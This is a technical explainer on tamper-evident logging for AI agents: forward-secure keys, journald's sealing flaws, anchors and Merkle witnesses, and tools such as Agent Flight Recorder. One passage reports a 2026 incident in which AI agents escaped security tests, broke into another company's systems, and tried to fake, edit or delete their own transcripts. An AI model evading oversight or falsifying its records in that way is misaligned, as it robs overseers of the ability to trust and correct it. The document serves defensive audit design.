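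The operating system can also copy keys to disk. When memory runs short, it moves some of the contents to a swap file, and a hibernating laptop saves all of them. Mishra and Sekar's *Sealing the Window* describes a logger called WinSeal that locks its list of keys in memory to keep it out of the swap file. WinSeal copies the keys into a part of the Linux kernel's memory that is never written to disk, then wipes the list. Mishra and Sekar acknowledge two remaining leaks but consider both unlikely to matter. Linux occasionally moves a locked page without clearing its old location, and the compiler may leave a copy of a key on the program's stack, its scratch space for function calls. An intruder with full control can read the stack directly, though, so the main protection there is that later function calls soon overwrite the copy.

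Erasing a key from a disk is harder than erasing it from memory. When a program overwrites a file on a solid-state drive, the drive usually writes the new data to a different place and clears the old one later. Some file systems do the same. An agent that saves its key to disk after every entry, so that it can continue after a crash, may therefore leave old keys on the disk. It could instead keep the key only in memory, but it would then need a new one after every crash. Or it could encrypt the saved key with a second key, held in a chip that can erase its own storage, and replace the second key at each update.

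A language-model agent can also leak a key through its transcript. If a tool prints the key, it goes into the model's prompt, the model provider's records and perhaps the agent's own memory files. The signing program should never give the key to the model or to any tool the model can call.

### Backups, snapshots and copied agents

Suppose a nightly backup copies the purchasing agent's directory after entry 3, when the current key is *A*₄. The agent later writes entries 4 and 5 and destroys their keys on time. A thief who finds the backup can hash *A*₄ to get *A*₅ and rewrite both entries. Because each key can be used to compute all the later ones, an evolving key protects only the entries older than the oldest surviving key.

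A snapshot of a virtual machine can be worse than an ordinary backup because it may include the machine's memory as well as its disk, so it can capture a key that the agent never saved to a file. Many agents run in hosted environments that the provider can pause and resume, and each pause may leave a copy of the key in the provider's storage.

Fresh randomness can limit the damage. By default, WinSeal draws a new random seed for its keys every 65,536 entries and records the seed in a log on a remote server. A snapshot does not contain seeds drawn after it, so a thief cannot use it to forge entries that depend on them. This works only because the verifier gets the seeds from a place the thief cannot alter. Fresh keys do not help in the same way in a certificate chain, because a thief with an old private key can introduce his own public key and continue the chain from there.

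Restoring a snapshot also returns the signer to an earlier key. If the owner restores the purchasing agent to its state after entry 3, the agent writes a second entry 4 with *A*₄, and both versions are valid. An attacker could restore the snapshot to make the agent lose entries 4 to 8. The agent would normally detect a shortened log because its current key would not match the last entry, but the snapshot also restores the matching key. To detect the rollback, the agent needs something that the restoration does not reset, such as a hardware counter or a record held by someone else.

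Some fast MACs also become unsafe if a signer uses the same key twice. QuickLog's MAC is meant to authenticate only one message per key. Hoang and colleagues show that anyone who has the tags of three suitable messages under one key can compute a valid tag for a fourth. An agent restored three times from the same snapshot could produce those three tags. HMAC does not have this weakness, so it is a better choice for agents that may be restored or copied.

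Running several copies of an agent in parallel creates a similar problem. Suppose an operator copies the purchasing agent after entry 5, and one copy writes a hundred more entries while the other sits idle. The idle copy still has *A*₆, and anyone who steals that key can forge all hundred entries. The operator should therefore give each copy its own key and log before it writes anything. Some hypervisors, the programs that run virtual machines, provide an identifier that changes whenever someone copies or restores a machine. The agent can check this identifier before it signs and stop if it has changed. This check does not protect against a thief who reads the key from a stolen snapshot without running it.

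### How long an entry stays unsealed

The unsealed window is the interval between an event and the destruction of the key that authenticates its entry. It includes the time before the program writes the entry, the time the entry waits for its tag, and the time the key remains in use afterwards. Changing the key after every entry shortens only the last.

With fixed epochs, the last and usually longest part of the delay in sealing an entry is the wait for the signer to destroy the epoch's key. An entry that arrives at a random moment in a 15-minute epoch waits seven and a half minutes on average.

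On a busy Linux machine, the delay before signing can matter as much. When a program opens a file or starts another program, the kernel creates a log message and puts it in a queue. A separate process later takes the message from the queue, and traditional secure loggers signed it only at that point. In *Logging to the Danger Zone*, Paccagnella, Liao and colleagues (2020) studied attacks that exploit this delay. An intruder who gains control of the machine while the messages recording the break-in are still in the queue can alter them. The logger then signs the false version, and every later check succeeds. According to Hoang and colleagues, this attack broke every Linux secure logger of the time, whether it relied on evolving keys or on special hardware.

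Mishra and Sekar measured how much time such an attacker has. They started with working exploits for 15 recent flaws that give an ordinary user full control of an Ubuntu machine, and chose the three fastest. These took 8, 10 and 15 milliseconds to take over the machine and stop the logger. They then ran several loggers under load and, once a second, compared the current time with the timestamp of the newest entry in the log file. Two standard loggers, auditd and sysdig, were between one and ten seconds behind. Their own earlier system, eAudit, was about 100 milliseconds behind under heavy load but about ten seconds behind on a nearly idle machine, because each processor core held its own messages until it next had work to do.

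WinSeal lets active cores send out the messages of idle ones, which cut the delay to between 0.7 and 5 milliseconds, with a peak below 10. This leaves little or no margin against an exploit that takes 8 milliseconds, so WinSeal can also sign each entry as soon as the kernel creates it.

The window between an event and its log entry can be far longer for an agent than for an operating system. If the purchasing agent writes its notes at five o'clock, a delivery at nine in the morning goes unrecorded for eight hours, however often the key changes. An intruder who gains access at noon can influence what the agent writes about the delivery without obtaining a key.

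An agent should also seal each tool call before carrying it out, and seal each result before the model reads it. In the example from the previous section, the attachment to a delivery notice installed the malware that stole the key. If the agent opens the attachment before recording it, the malware can interfere with the entry. If the agent first writes and seals an entry saying that it is about to open the attachment, that entry is already safe when the malware starts.

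### What immediate sealing costs

Paccagnella and colleagues built KennyLoggings, which signs each message in the kernel before it enters the queue. Signing has to be fast because every program that triggers a log message must wait for the signature. In their tests, KennyLoggings slowed log-intensive applications by 8% to 11%.

Hoang and colleagues designed QuickLog and its successor, QuickLog2, to be faster. Both use AES with a fixed, publicly known key and mix the secret key into the data before and after encryption, which avoids setting up the cipher again for every entry. Signing a 256-byte message took 205 nanoseconds with QuickLog2 and 362 with KennyLoggings. On a 36-core server running four common server programs and logging 3,000 to 11,000 entries a second, QuickLog2 increased running time by 4–6% and KennyLoggings by 9–11%.

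Mishra and Sekar ran three heavier benchmarks on one to eight cores, including one that produced about 300,000 entries a second on a single core. Both older systems made the programs several times slower on one core and added about 3,000% overhead on eight. When Mishra and Sekar reduced the load to the levels used in the original papers, the overhead was around 10%, similar to what those papers reported. The older systems slowed down under heavy load because all the cores had to take turns to sign. In WinSeal, the cores take turns only to get a sequence number, and each then computes its own tag. Signing in WinSeal added 5.5%, for a total logging overhead of 15%.

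Zhao and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with Nitro, which gives each core its own key and running tag. They repeated each experiment 30 times on virtual machines with 36 logical cores. QuickLog2's overhead ranged from 16% to 895%, and Nitro performed 10 to 25 times better in the stress tests and 2 to 10 times better in everyday applications. In a simulated mail server under heavy load, QuickLog2 lost 94% of log entries and Nitro lost 0.4%. Adding Nitro's signatures to eAudit without redesigning the rest of eAudit raised its losses in that test from 2% to 36%.

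Lost entries affect security as well as completeness. Mishra and Sekar note that an attacker without special privileges could overload a machine to make it drop the entries recording the attack. In KennyLoggings and QuickLog2, one lost entry puts the verifier's keys out of sync with the signer's, so every later check fails. WinSeal chooses each key by the entry's sequence number, so later entries remain verifiable and the gap is visible.

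Nitro seals each entry by signing it immediately, but may keep it in memory for more than a second before writing it to disk. An intruder who arrives before then can destroy the sealed entry, but the final check will reveal that something is missing.

An agent writes so few entries that, unlike most busy web servers, it can wait for each signature and stop work if it cannot save an entry.

### Sealing in journald

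The most widely installed forward-secure log is part of the Linux system logger journald, which has offered sealing as an optional feature since 2012. In *Security Analysis of Forward Secure Log Sealing in Journald*, Dörre and Ottenhues found that for eleven years an intruder could rewrite the sealed history without detection, although nobody had broken the cryptography.

By default, journald changes its key every 15 minutes. At the end of each interval, it computes an HMAC tag over the new entries, writes the tag into the log file and replaces the key. The administrator keeps a verification key on another machine and copies the log there to check it.

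Epochs are tied to clock time, so the administrator can check one afternoon's entries without processing the whole log. To check entries from epoch 20,000, a verifier using an ordinary hash chain would first have to compute every earlier key. Marson and Poettering designed a seekable key generator to avoid this. Like Bellare and Miner's signature scheme, it squares a number modulo *N* at each step. The signer knows only *N* and can only move forward one step at a time, but anyone who also knows the two secret primes whose product is *N* can compute the key for any later epoch directly.

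With *N* = 77 and a starting value of 4, squaring ten times modulo *N* gives 25. A verifier who knows that 77 = 7 × 11 can get the same result with less work. Squaring ten times raises 4 to the power 2¹⁰ = 1,024, and the verifier can replace that exponent with its remainder after division by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60. The remainder is 4, and 4⁴ = 256, which is 25 modulo 77. For an *N* of 3,072 bits and a year of one-second epochs, this shortcut replaces more than 31 million squarings with a few thousand multiplications.

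The primes also make it possible to take square roots and recover earlier keys, so they must never remain on the signer's machine.

Because journald ties keys to the clock, it leaves the current key on the disk when the computer shuts down. If the computer stops at 8:20, journald tags the latest entries but keeps the key that covers 8:15 to 8:30, in case the computer restarts before 8:30. Anyone who copies the disk while the computer is off can rewrite every entry since 8:15.

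### The missing checks

The most serious flaw was that journald's verification accepted entries dated before the epoch of the key that sealed them, though it rejected entries dated after it. An intruder who had only the 11:30 key could use it to seal a false entry dated 9:05, and the log would pass verification. In the purchasing example, the intruder could change the supplier's account number this way, even though the signer had destroyed the 9:05 key hours before. The verifier closes this gap by checking that the time of every entry falls within the epoch of its key.

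That check must use a trustworthy time. Dörre and Ottenhues point out in *Secure Logging in between Theory and Practice*, a longer version of their analysis, that journald stores its own timestamp with each entry and may also store one supplied by the program that sent the message. By default the viewer displays the program's timestamp, which the verifier does not check. An agent's log should take its times from the signer, because a misled agent can write any date into the text of an entry.

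Another flaw let an intruder delete the end of a log undetected. If no messages arrived during an epoch, journald changed the key but wrote no tag, so an epoch with deleted entries looked the same as an empty one. Bellare and Yee's design had avoided this in the 1990s by requiring an end marker for every epoch, including empty ones. Dörre and Ottenhues recommended the same fix, but let one tag cover several epochs skipped while a computer was asleep. The verifier then rejects any log in which an epoch is missing.

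The third flaw was in the index. A journald file contains log entries and a set of links for finding them quickly, for instance all the messages from one program. The tags cover the entries but not the links, because journald has to update the links as the log grows. The verifier tested the links for consistency, but it did not check that the index listed every field and value in the sealed entries, or that each link led to an entry containing the right value. An intruder could therefore alter the links so that a filtered view left out genuine entries or included unrelated ones, and verification would still succeed.

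This flaw especially affects agents, which usually search their memory for entries related to the task rather than reading all of it. If the purchasing agent verifies every entry but searches through an unprotected index, an attacker can remove the owner's payment rule from the index. The rule remains in the file with a valid signature, but the agent never sees it. The simplest remedy is to rebuild the index from verified entries at every restart.

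### The dispute and the repairs

Dörre and Ottenhues reported the flaws to the developers of systemd, the software package that includes journald, in January 2023. The developers replied in February that they were investigating, and stopped responding in March without acknowledging any vulnerability. The researchers published their findings in June. All three flaws are listed as disputed in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. According to the US National Vulnerability Database's page on the index flaw, *CVE-2023-31437 Detail* (2023), the vendor reportedly denied that the findings were vulnerabilities.

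The developers have not explained their reasons to the researchers. In their documentation, they promised only that sealing could protect log files from unnoticed alteration, and did not specify what an attacker might be able to do. Even by that standard, the flaw that let attackers forge old entries looks like a clear failure, because the feature is meant to detect such changes after a break-in. In August the researchers submitted fixes for the first two flaws. The developers merged them in October and November and released them in systemd 255 in December 2023. The researchers also wrote a patch for the index, but it was not among the merged changes.

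The fix for deleted log endings is weaker than the one Dörre and Ottenhues proposed. They wanted journald to stop adding a tag at shutdown, because these extra tags can put several tags in the same epoch, and the verifier cannot tell which was the last. The developers kept the shutdown tag and required only that no epoch be missing. If journald stopped and restarted during the last complete epoch before a break-in, an intruder can still delete the entries written after the stop without being detected.

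Dörre and Ottenhues also proved a corrected scheme secure. Their security game resembles Bellare and Yee's, but the attacker must produce a whole log that passes verification and contains different messages from the real log for the epochs before the break-in. The scheme numbers its tags and marks the last one in each epoch. If the attacker's log is shorter than the real one, a final mark is missing and verification fails. If it is longer or has different contents, it must contain a tag that the signer never made, for an epoch whose key no longer exists. The attacker would have to break the MAC to produce that tag.

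The proof does not apply fully to systemd 255, which lacks the final mark. It also treats the log as a simple list, so it does not cover the index. It assumes that the signer erases old keys. Dörre and Ottenhues add that further work is needed to determine whether journald detects gaps in a log that spans several files.

### Where to keep the key

If the key is in the agent's process, any code that runs there can copy it. That includes a malicious add-on, and perhaps a tool that can read the program's memory or settings. Forward security still protects the entries already sealed, but the thief can keep signing from another computer long after the owner has cleaned the first one.

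A separate signing service, running under its own user account, keeps the key where the agent cannot read it. The agent submits the contents of an entry, and the service adds the sequence number and the time from its own clock, signs the result and advances the key. An intruder who controls the agent can still get signatures on invented deliveries and approvals, because the service cannot check whether they happened. But the intruder cannot date these entries before the break-in or reuse an earlier entry's sequence number.

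A separate service does not protect against someone who controls the whole machine. *SealFS* (Soriano-Salvador and Guardiola-Múzquiz, 2021) considers intruders who can run code in the kernel or even the hypervisor. Either kind of intruder can usually read the memory of every ordinary process, including the signer's. The service then gives no more protection than keeping the key in the agent's process, except that its evolving key still protects earlier entries.

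Protected hardware is also meant to resist this intruder. A trusted platform module (TPM) is a small chip that stores keys and performs certain operations with them. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an area of the main processor that can run a whole program isolated from the operating system.

*EmLog* describes a logger of this kind for small devices. An ordinary program collects log messages and passes them to a signing program in the TEE, which groups them into blocks and protects each block. Before handing over any entries, the TEE can prove to a remote verifier that it is running the expected program. On a development board, the logger handled 430 to 625 entries a second with about one megabyte of memory. That rate is more than enough for an agent, though too slow for a busy server's kernel log. The stored logs took up five times as much space as unprotected ones.

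Every message still passes through the ordinary operating system before it reaches the TEE, so an intruder who has taken over that system can change the message first. *EmLog* therefore does not try to protect entries that arrive after the takeover.

*EmLog* also depends heavily on the hardware remaining secure, because it derives all its MAC keys from the device's single root key. If the key for one block leaks, the thief can forge only later blocks in the same group, but someone who extracts the root key can regenerate every key the device has ever used. *EmLog* acknowledges that programming errors can expose secrets in a TEE. A safer design would evolve the key inside the hardware and keep no root key there, so that someone who breaks the hardware finds only the current key.

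| Location of the key | What an intruder in the agent's process can do | What else can expose the key |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's process | Copy the key and sign anywhere | Memory dumps, snapshots, careless tools |
| A separate service | Request signatures on new false entries | Control of the whole machine, snapshots |
| Protected hardware | Request signatures on new false entries | Flaws in the hardware or the program inside it |

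A physical chip that keeps the entry count can also solve the problem of restored snapshots. Restoring the agent's disk and memory does not roll back the chip's count, so the signer can refuse to continue from an old state. But many cloud machines have only a virtual TPM, which is software run by the hypervisor. If the provider saves the virtual TPM's state with the rest of the machine, restoring the snapshot rolls back the counter too. An operator who relies on a hardware counter should check which kind the machine has.

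None of these arrangements stops an intruder from deleting the log file. *HardLog* addresses this by storing entries on a separate audit device that accepts only additions. It reports that existing systems often left entries unprotected for tens of seconds because sending each one to safe storage immediately was too slow. The HardLog device stores the most critical entries before the program that caused them can continue, and the rest within 15 milliseconds. The system requires special equipment and a modified Linux kernel. An agent could get much of the same benefit by sending each entry out at once, as Schneier and Kelsey advise, and waiting for confirmation before it acts.

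## Outside witnesses to the state of a log

Sending every log entry to another machine gives that machine a copy of everything the agent remembers. Often it is enough to send an anchor, which is a digest of the log that the signer deposits with an outside party, who records when it arrived. Nobody can feasibly construct a different log with the same digest, so a log that matches the anchor must have existed in exactly that form by the recorded time.

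### What an anchor proves

*How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991) starts from the laboratory notebook, whose sewn-in, numbered pages make tampering visible, especially if a notary stamps them regularly. Changes to a digital file leave no such traces, so the paper proposes stamping a digest of the data instead of stamping the medium.

The proof shows only that an entry is no newer than the anchor; the entry could be a minute or a year older. According to Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992), in *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping*, a document can be shown to have been created after a given moment only if it reports something that nobody could have predicted before then. An agent can meet this requirement by copying the outside party's signed receipt for each anchor into the next log entry. Every entry written between two anchors then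 has both an earliest and a latest possible date.

An anchor proves that a log existed by a certain time, but not who wrote it, whether it is true, or whether the machine was sound at the time. In *A Black Box for Agentic Processes*, Brömme (2026) warns that a compromised logging program could suppress a real exchange and anchor a harmless substitute. If the thief in the purchasing example invents an approval as entry 7, and the agent anchors its log after entry 8, the anchor proves only that the false entry existed by then.

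### A fixed key with an anchor

Suppose the purchasing agent signs every entry with one fixed key and sends a digest of its log to an outside service after entry 5. The thief steals the key a few minutes later, changes the account number in entry 2 and signs the altered history again. All the signatures verify, but the forged log's digest doesn't match the one the service holds. Deleting entries 4 and 5 would also cause a mismatch. Using a new key for every entry would not make entries 1 to 5 any safer or entries 6 to 8 any less exposed.

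Bayer and colleagues explain that the fixed key does no harm here because a signature time-stamped before the key was compromised remains valid. Only the legitimate signer could have made it at that time. They stamp the document and its signature together, which matters if anyone can submit digests to the service. If the anchor covered only the contents, an attacker could submit the digest of a false history in March, steal the key in April, and then sign that history. An anchor that also covers the signatures prevents this, because the attacker could not have made them in March.

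An anchor requires a working connection before the theft and an outside party that keeps the digest and records the time honestly. It does not require the agent to erase anything, so a thief who finds an old key in a forgotten backup cannot use it to change anchored entries. An evolving key needs no outside party when an entry is written, but it fails if any copy of an old key survives.

Anchoring and key evolution also compensate for each other's weaknesses. If the last anchor came after entry 3, a thief who stole a fixed key could rewrite entries 4 and 5, but an evolving key would still protect them. *Accountability of Things* combines the two for smart devices with unreliable connections. Each device sends a trusted "log notary" the digest and timestamp of every entry, together with a value from a forward-secure hash chain, so the notary can detect changes to entries that were still waiting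 to be sent when an intruder compromised the device.

An anchor also exposes a restored snapshot, because restoring the agent does not roll back the outside party's record.

Schneier and Kelsey considered their log "strictly more powerful" than sending digests to a time-stamping server, because its separate key for each entry lets the trusted machine disclose some entries without the others, and because it gives some protection when an attacker blocks the connection. These advantages are real, but "strictly" is too strong, because anyone with the log's first key can forge all of it, while nobody can forge a log to match an anchor that an honest service already holds.

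### Time-stamps that constrain the time-stamper

A service that signs digests and dates could collude with a customer to sign a false date. Haber and Stornetta prevent this by linking each certificate to its neighbours.

1. The service gives request number *n* a signed certificate containing *n*, the time, the client's identity, the client's digest and some linking information, *L*ₙ.
2. *L*ₙ consists of the time, client and digest of the previous request, together with H(*L*ₙ₋₁).
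3. When the next request arrives, the service tells the first client who made it.

Someone who doubts a certificate can ask the next client for their certificate, which must contain the disputed digest, and can continue along the chain in either direction. The service cannot back-date a document, because the clients on both sides of the false date already have their certificates, and it cannot post-date one, because it has not yet received the requests that will immediately precede the false date. The service can cheat only by fabricating a chain longer than any sceptic will follow.

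Their second scheme needs no central service. The document's digest seeds a pseudorandom generator that selects *k* clients, and each of them signs the digest and the time. To get a false date, a forger must find a digest that selects only dishonest clients. If a fraction *ε* of clients is dishonest, this takes about (1/*ε*)ᵏ attempts. With one client in ten dishonest and 20 witnesses, the forger needs about 10²⁰ attempts. If nine in ten are dishonest, the same protection requires about 440 witnesses.

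Bayer and colleagues proposed combining all the digests from one round in a Merkle tree, so that the service needs to publish only the root, for instance in a newspaper that libraries will keep. With a million documents in a round, each client stores 20 digests to prove that its document was included. According to Decentralized Thoughts' *The First Blockchain or How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (2020), the company Surety has used these ideas since 1995 and has printed its current digest in *The New York Times*.

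If the hash function is likely to fail, the owner of a log can renew its time-stamps using a stronger hash function. Haber and Stornetta first suggested stamping only the old certificate. Their later paper corrects this by requiring the new stamp to cover the log itself as well, because otherwise someone who can find two documents with the same old digest could substitute one for the other under a genuine certificate.

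### Logs that witness each other

Schneier and Kelsey proposed that logging machines act as witnesses for one another. If the purchasing agent regularly deals with a supplier's agent, the exchange works as follows.

1. The purchasing agent logs that it is about to exchange digests with the supplier's agent, then sends its latest chain value and the time.
2. The supplier's agent checks that the time is roughly right, copies the chain value into its own log, and replies with its own latest chain value.
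3. The purchasing agent writes that reply into its log.

Each log now contains a digest of the other. A thief who rewrites entry 2 in the purchasing log would also have to alter the supplier's log, and then every log that has since exchanged digests with the supplier's. Schneier and Kelsey had in mind electronic wallets that would exchange digests whenever they exchanged money, so that a bank could later trace a tampered wallet.

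A peer can replace the trusted machine by holding the log's first key, but anyone who takes over the peer can rewrite the log. To reduce the risk, the logging machine can keep parallel logs with several peers. It can also announce the number of its final entry in advance, so that the peer can compute the authentication key for that entry and the decryption keys for all entries, and then destroy the first key. An intruder on the peer can then read the log and close it, but cannot alter earlier entries.

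Two agents that run the same software for the same firm make poor witnesses for each other, since one attack may well succeed against both. A supplier is a better witness because its system is separate and it has its own reasons to keep the record accurate.

### History trees

An auditor who holds an old anchor and receives a much longer log needs to check whether the new log still contains the old one. With a hash chain, the auditor needs every entry in between. Crosby and Wallach designed the history tree, a Merkle tree that grows with the log, to shorten this check. A membership proof shows that a particular entry is under a given root. A consistency proof, which they call an incremental proof, shows that a later root covers the same early entries as an earlier root.

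Suppose the purchasing agent anchors the root *R*₅ after entry 5 and *R*₈ after entry 8. The consistency proof contains four digests, for the group 1–4, entry 5, entry 6 and the pair 7–8. The auditor first combines the digests for 1–4 and 5, leaving the places for later entries empty, and must get *R*₅. The auditor then combines all four and must get *R*₈. If someone changed entry 2 between the two anchors, the digest for 1–4 would change, and no single value for that digest could produce both roots.

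Crosby and Wallach's prototype needed about 3 kilobytes of data to prove that a randomly chosen event was in a log of 80 million events, while a hash chain might need 800 megabytes. Maniatis and Baker had earlier shortened such proofs in *Authenticated Append-only Skip Lists* by adding shortcuts to a hash chain. Crosby and Wallach objected that an auditor new to the log would still need every event to check that the different paths through the log agree.

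A history tree can also protect searches, which an intruder can manipulate when the index is unprotected, as journald's is. Each node stores a summary of the labels on the entries below it, such as whether any is a payment rule, and the digests cover these summaries. When the agent searches for payment rules, it receives the matching entries and a proof that the skipped parts of the tree contain none. An intruder could not hide the owner's rule without changing the root, provided the agent labelled the entry correctly when writing it.

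These proofs are useful only if somebody asks for them. Crosby and Wallach point out that a logger who knows nobody will check a particular root can tamper with the entries under it. Clients must therefore pass each new root to an auditor immediately. Even if the logger was honest until a break-in, auditors still need consistency proofs, because the intruder can roll the log back to an earlier state and continue it along a new branch.

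### Two histories from one signer

A signer equivocates if it shows different histories to different readers. Suppose the thief who controls the purchasing agent after entry 5 writes two versions of entry 6. The owner's copy records that the agent cancelled an order, and the supplier's copy records that the agent confirmed it. The thief then adds separate entries 7 and 8 to each copy.

Evolving keys do not prevent this, because they protect only entries whose keys no longer exist. The two histories separate at entry 6, whose key the thief still has. The thief can use that key twice and derive the later keys separately for each copy. A dishonest owner could do the same from entry 1 without any theft. Each reader can confirm that their copy is consistent with everything they saw before, so readers will discover the fraud only by comparing copies with each other or with a shared record.

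Certificate Transparency provides such a record for the web. The companies that certify websites' identities must enter each certificate in public, append-only logs built as Merkle trees, where anyone can look for false ones. A log operator answers each submission with a signed promise to include the certificate, typically within 24 hours. *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (Treitz, 2026) describes how a dishonest operator can break this promise or show different trees to different readers.

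In a formal analysis, Treitz found that the basic system can identify the parties responsible for an attack only if the log is honest. Gossip, in which readers compare their views of the log, did not remove this assumption. An auditing service that Google runs for some Chrome users did remove it, by checking that the logs contain the entries promised to those users. An agent that deposits its digest in a public log should likewise come back for a membership proof rather than rely on the log's promise to include the digest.

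Independent witnesses can prevent a split view before anyone relies on it. As transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* explains, a witness signs a log's new root only after checking a consistency proof against the last root it signed. One honest witness is enough to show that a log has only grown. Readers must require signatures from a quorum of witnesses to show that everyone sees the same log.

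The size of the quorum determines how many dishonest witnesses the system can tolerate. If readers require *q* signatures from *n* witnesses, two conflicting roots need 2*q* signatures, so at least 2*q* − *n* witnesses must sign both, which an honest witness would not do. With 15 witnesses and a quorum of 8, one dishonest witness could make a split view possible, while a quorum of 11 would raise that number to seven.

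Witnesses do not judge what the entries contain, so they would sign a log full of entries the thief made up, as long as it grew consistently. The public witness networks are also young. The one that transparency.dev describes has 15 dedicated devices held by trusted custodians, but a single team, Google's TrustFabric, is responsible for all of them. The team also lists development witnesses on transparency.dev and warns users not to rely on them. Geomys' *The Navigli Staging Witness* describes another test service, whose operators expect bugs.

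Other designers want to expose split views without a public bulletin board. *Fortress* (2026) explores using existing connections between participants, such as a messaging service's contact lists. *VCT* (2026), a system for verifying transcripts of conversations with language models, compares roots across one user's devices. Its records are not purely append-only, so two incompatible histories are not necessarily evidence of fraud. The same problem would arise if an operator copied an agent and let both copies continue the same log, which is another reason to give each copy its own log.

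In March 2026 the Internet Engineering Task Force published Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues' *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, which defines a general standard for publishing signed statements in this way.

### Agent Flight Recorder

Agents sometimes try to alter their own records. Brömme cites an investigation of a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models escaped from internal security tests and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Investigators from the research organisations METR and Redwood Research found that about 700 agents took part. They documented attempts to fake, edit or delete transcripts, and a few successful demonstrations of faked tool calls. Anchors would have exposed changes made to a record after it was anchored, but they would not have stopped the attack. Brömme's architecture is a proposal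 without a tested implementation.

Bindschaedler and colleagues built and tested Agent Flight Recorder. It turns each tool call into a structured event with eight parts, including the action the model proposed, the policy checks, any human approval, what actually ran and what changed. It leaves out the model's reasoning. The recorder links the events in a hash chain and builds a Merkle tree over each batch, usually of 100 events. It then hashes the tree's root *M*ₜ together with the previous batch's result:

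*R*ₜ = H(*M*ₜ ‖ *R*ₜ₋₁).

Only this 32-byte value and a pointer to the previous one go onto a public blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain jointly and nobody can easily rewrite. If someone deletes a whole batch, the next batch's pointer no longer matches.

Bindschaedler and colleagues chose a blockchain for disputes between organisations that have not agreed on a witness in advance. They recommend simpler methods elsewhere: storage that nobody can overwrite for internal audits, and a transparency log or time-stamping authority for partners who already share an auditor. Even with a blockchain, the two sides must agree on which account belongs to the recorder, so that a verifier can reject a false history anchored from another account. The blockchain stores no events, so if the agent's disk holds the only copy of the log, a thief can still destroy it.

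The main tests used synthetic workloads of up to 10,000 tool calls, repeated 30 times with different random seeds. The full system added a median of 48 microseconds per event, compared with 20 for plain text logging, and used 512 bytes of storage. The slowest 1% of events took about 30 milliseconds or more, because the recorder prepares a blockchain transaction at the end of each batch. Five recorded runs of a real coding agent showed a similar pattern but contained only 38 events in total.

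To test tampering detection, Bindschaedler and colleagues edited, deleted and reordered events at ten positions in a 10,000-event log. The hash chain alone exposed every reordering and nine out of ten edits and deletions, missing only those to the last event. Adding the Merkle trees exposed those too. Forked histories went undetected until the anchors were added, after which the verifier detected all ten.

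A capable intruder would be harder to detect than the simulated attacker in these tests. The hash chain's success implies that this attacker did not recompute the later links, even though doing so requires no key. The Merkle trees protect the last event only if the intruder cannot also replace the stored digests. Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge that detecting a truncated log after a compromise requires copies held elsewhere. The most convincing result is therefore the detection of forks, which relied on anchors outside the attacker's control. The researchers did not compare the recorder with a time-stamping service or a signed log, and the recorder cannot detect an action that bypasses it.

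### NovaFabric

*NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) relies on more conventional witnesses. It packages the record of a whole agent run and signs it. A time-stamping authority then signs the package's digest with the time, under the internet standard RFC 3161. NovaFabric also enters the package in a Merkle log kept separately for each customer, and independent witnesses co-sign the log's roots.

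The time-stamp dates one run but would not reveal that someone had deleted another. An auditor with a saved root of the Merkle log can prove that a run has been deleted or replaced, as long as the run had entered the log. Agent Flight Recorder's anchors provide both the date and this proof, but up to a batch of events can be left waiting for an anchor.

NovaFabric's verifier rejected all three kinds of tampering in its tests. Seyedkazemi Ardebili acknowledges that this depends on an honest key holder, because a dishonest one could sign a false record that no later check would detect. NovaFabric's recording adds some overhead but must never stall the agent, so it drops or summarises events when its local storage is full. In ten test scenarios it recorded every expected model call, but captured only about 65% of the types of evidence the scenarios called for. For large installations, a separate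 collector signs the events after the agent has written them to disk, which leaves them unsealed in between.

### How often to anchor

If the signing key never changes, a thief who has it can rewrite everything logged since the last anchor. Bindschaedler and colleagues calculated the cost of anchoring more often. They measured the computing work needed for 100 anchors on a test network, then applied assumed prices for Ethereum, a large public blockchain, and for a "layer 2" network, which settles transactions on Ethereum in bulk.

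| Events per anchor | Exposed interval at one event a second | Layer 2 cost per 100,000 events | Ethereum cost per 100,000 events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | $22.95 | $68,850 |
| 100 | 100 seconds | $2.30 | $6,885 |
| 1,000 | About 17 minutes | $0.23 | $689 |

Larger batches cost proportionally less but leave more entries exposed. A thief who arrives at a random moment will find about half a batch unanchored, or 50 events in the middle row. Fees vary, so the dollar figures are only a guide. At about a quarter of a cent per layer 2 anchor, the purchasing agent could anchor 1,000 entries a day individually for around $2.30.

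The purchasing agent does not need to anchor every entry so quickly. Brömme suggests anchoring high-impact events such as approvals and data transfers immediately, and routine messages in periodic batches. Under that policy, the agent would anchor a payment approval and wait for confirmation before sending the money.

*Accountability of Things* reduces the amount of outside evidence that must be stored to locate a change. Its notary keeps one root an hour, with extra check data that narrows any alteration down to less than a second of the log. This takes about 8 kilobytes per device per hour, however many entries the device writes.

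An intruder may also block the connection to stop anchors from getting out. Agent Flight Recorder lets the agent continue without them, so the exposed interval grows until the connection returns. A purchasing agent could instead suspend payments. It should also anchor on a fixed schedule, even when it has no new log entries, so that an outside monitor can raise an alarm as soon as an anchor is late.

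## Which entries remain trustworthy

After the owner discovers the theft, the purchasing agent restarts with eight entries that all pass verification, and it has to decide which of them to act on. Until now it could reason that an entry verifies, so its earlier self wrote it. That inference depends on four premises:

1. The signer sealed the entry before the compromise time.
2. The signer destroyed the old key, and no copy of it survived.
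3. The scheme is sound, so nobody can make a valid signature or tag without the key.
4. The checking program works correctly, and nobody has replaced it or the public key.

Together they leave only one possible author. Because the scheme is sound, whoever made the signature had the key for that epoch. The attacker never had it, because the signer destroyed it before the attacker arrived and left no copy to find. And because the checking program and the public key are genuine, the signature really is valid. (Whether the entry is true is a separate question, since a signer will also sign a mistake.)

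| What went wrong | Premise that fails | Entries an attacker can forge |
|---|---|---|
| The thief arrived while an hourly key was still in use | Sealed before the compromise | Everything from that hour onwards |
| A nightly backup kept an old key | Old key destroyed | Everything from the backup's epoch onwards |
| The agent used one fixed key | Old key destroyed | All |
| The log used BM-FssAgg, a broken aggregate signature | Sound scheme | Potentially all |
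| journald's old checker accepted past entries sealed with a newer key | Correct checking program | All |
| An intruder swapped the public key | Genuine public key | All |

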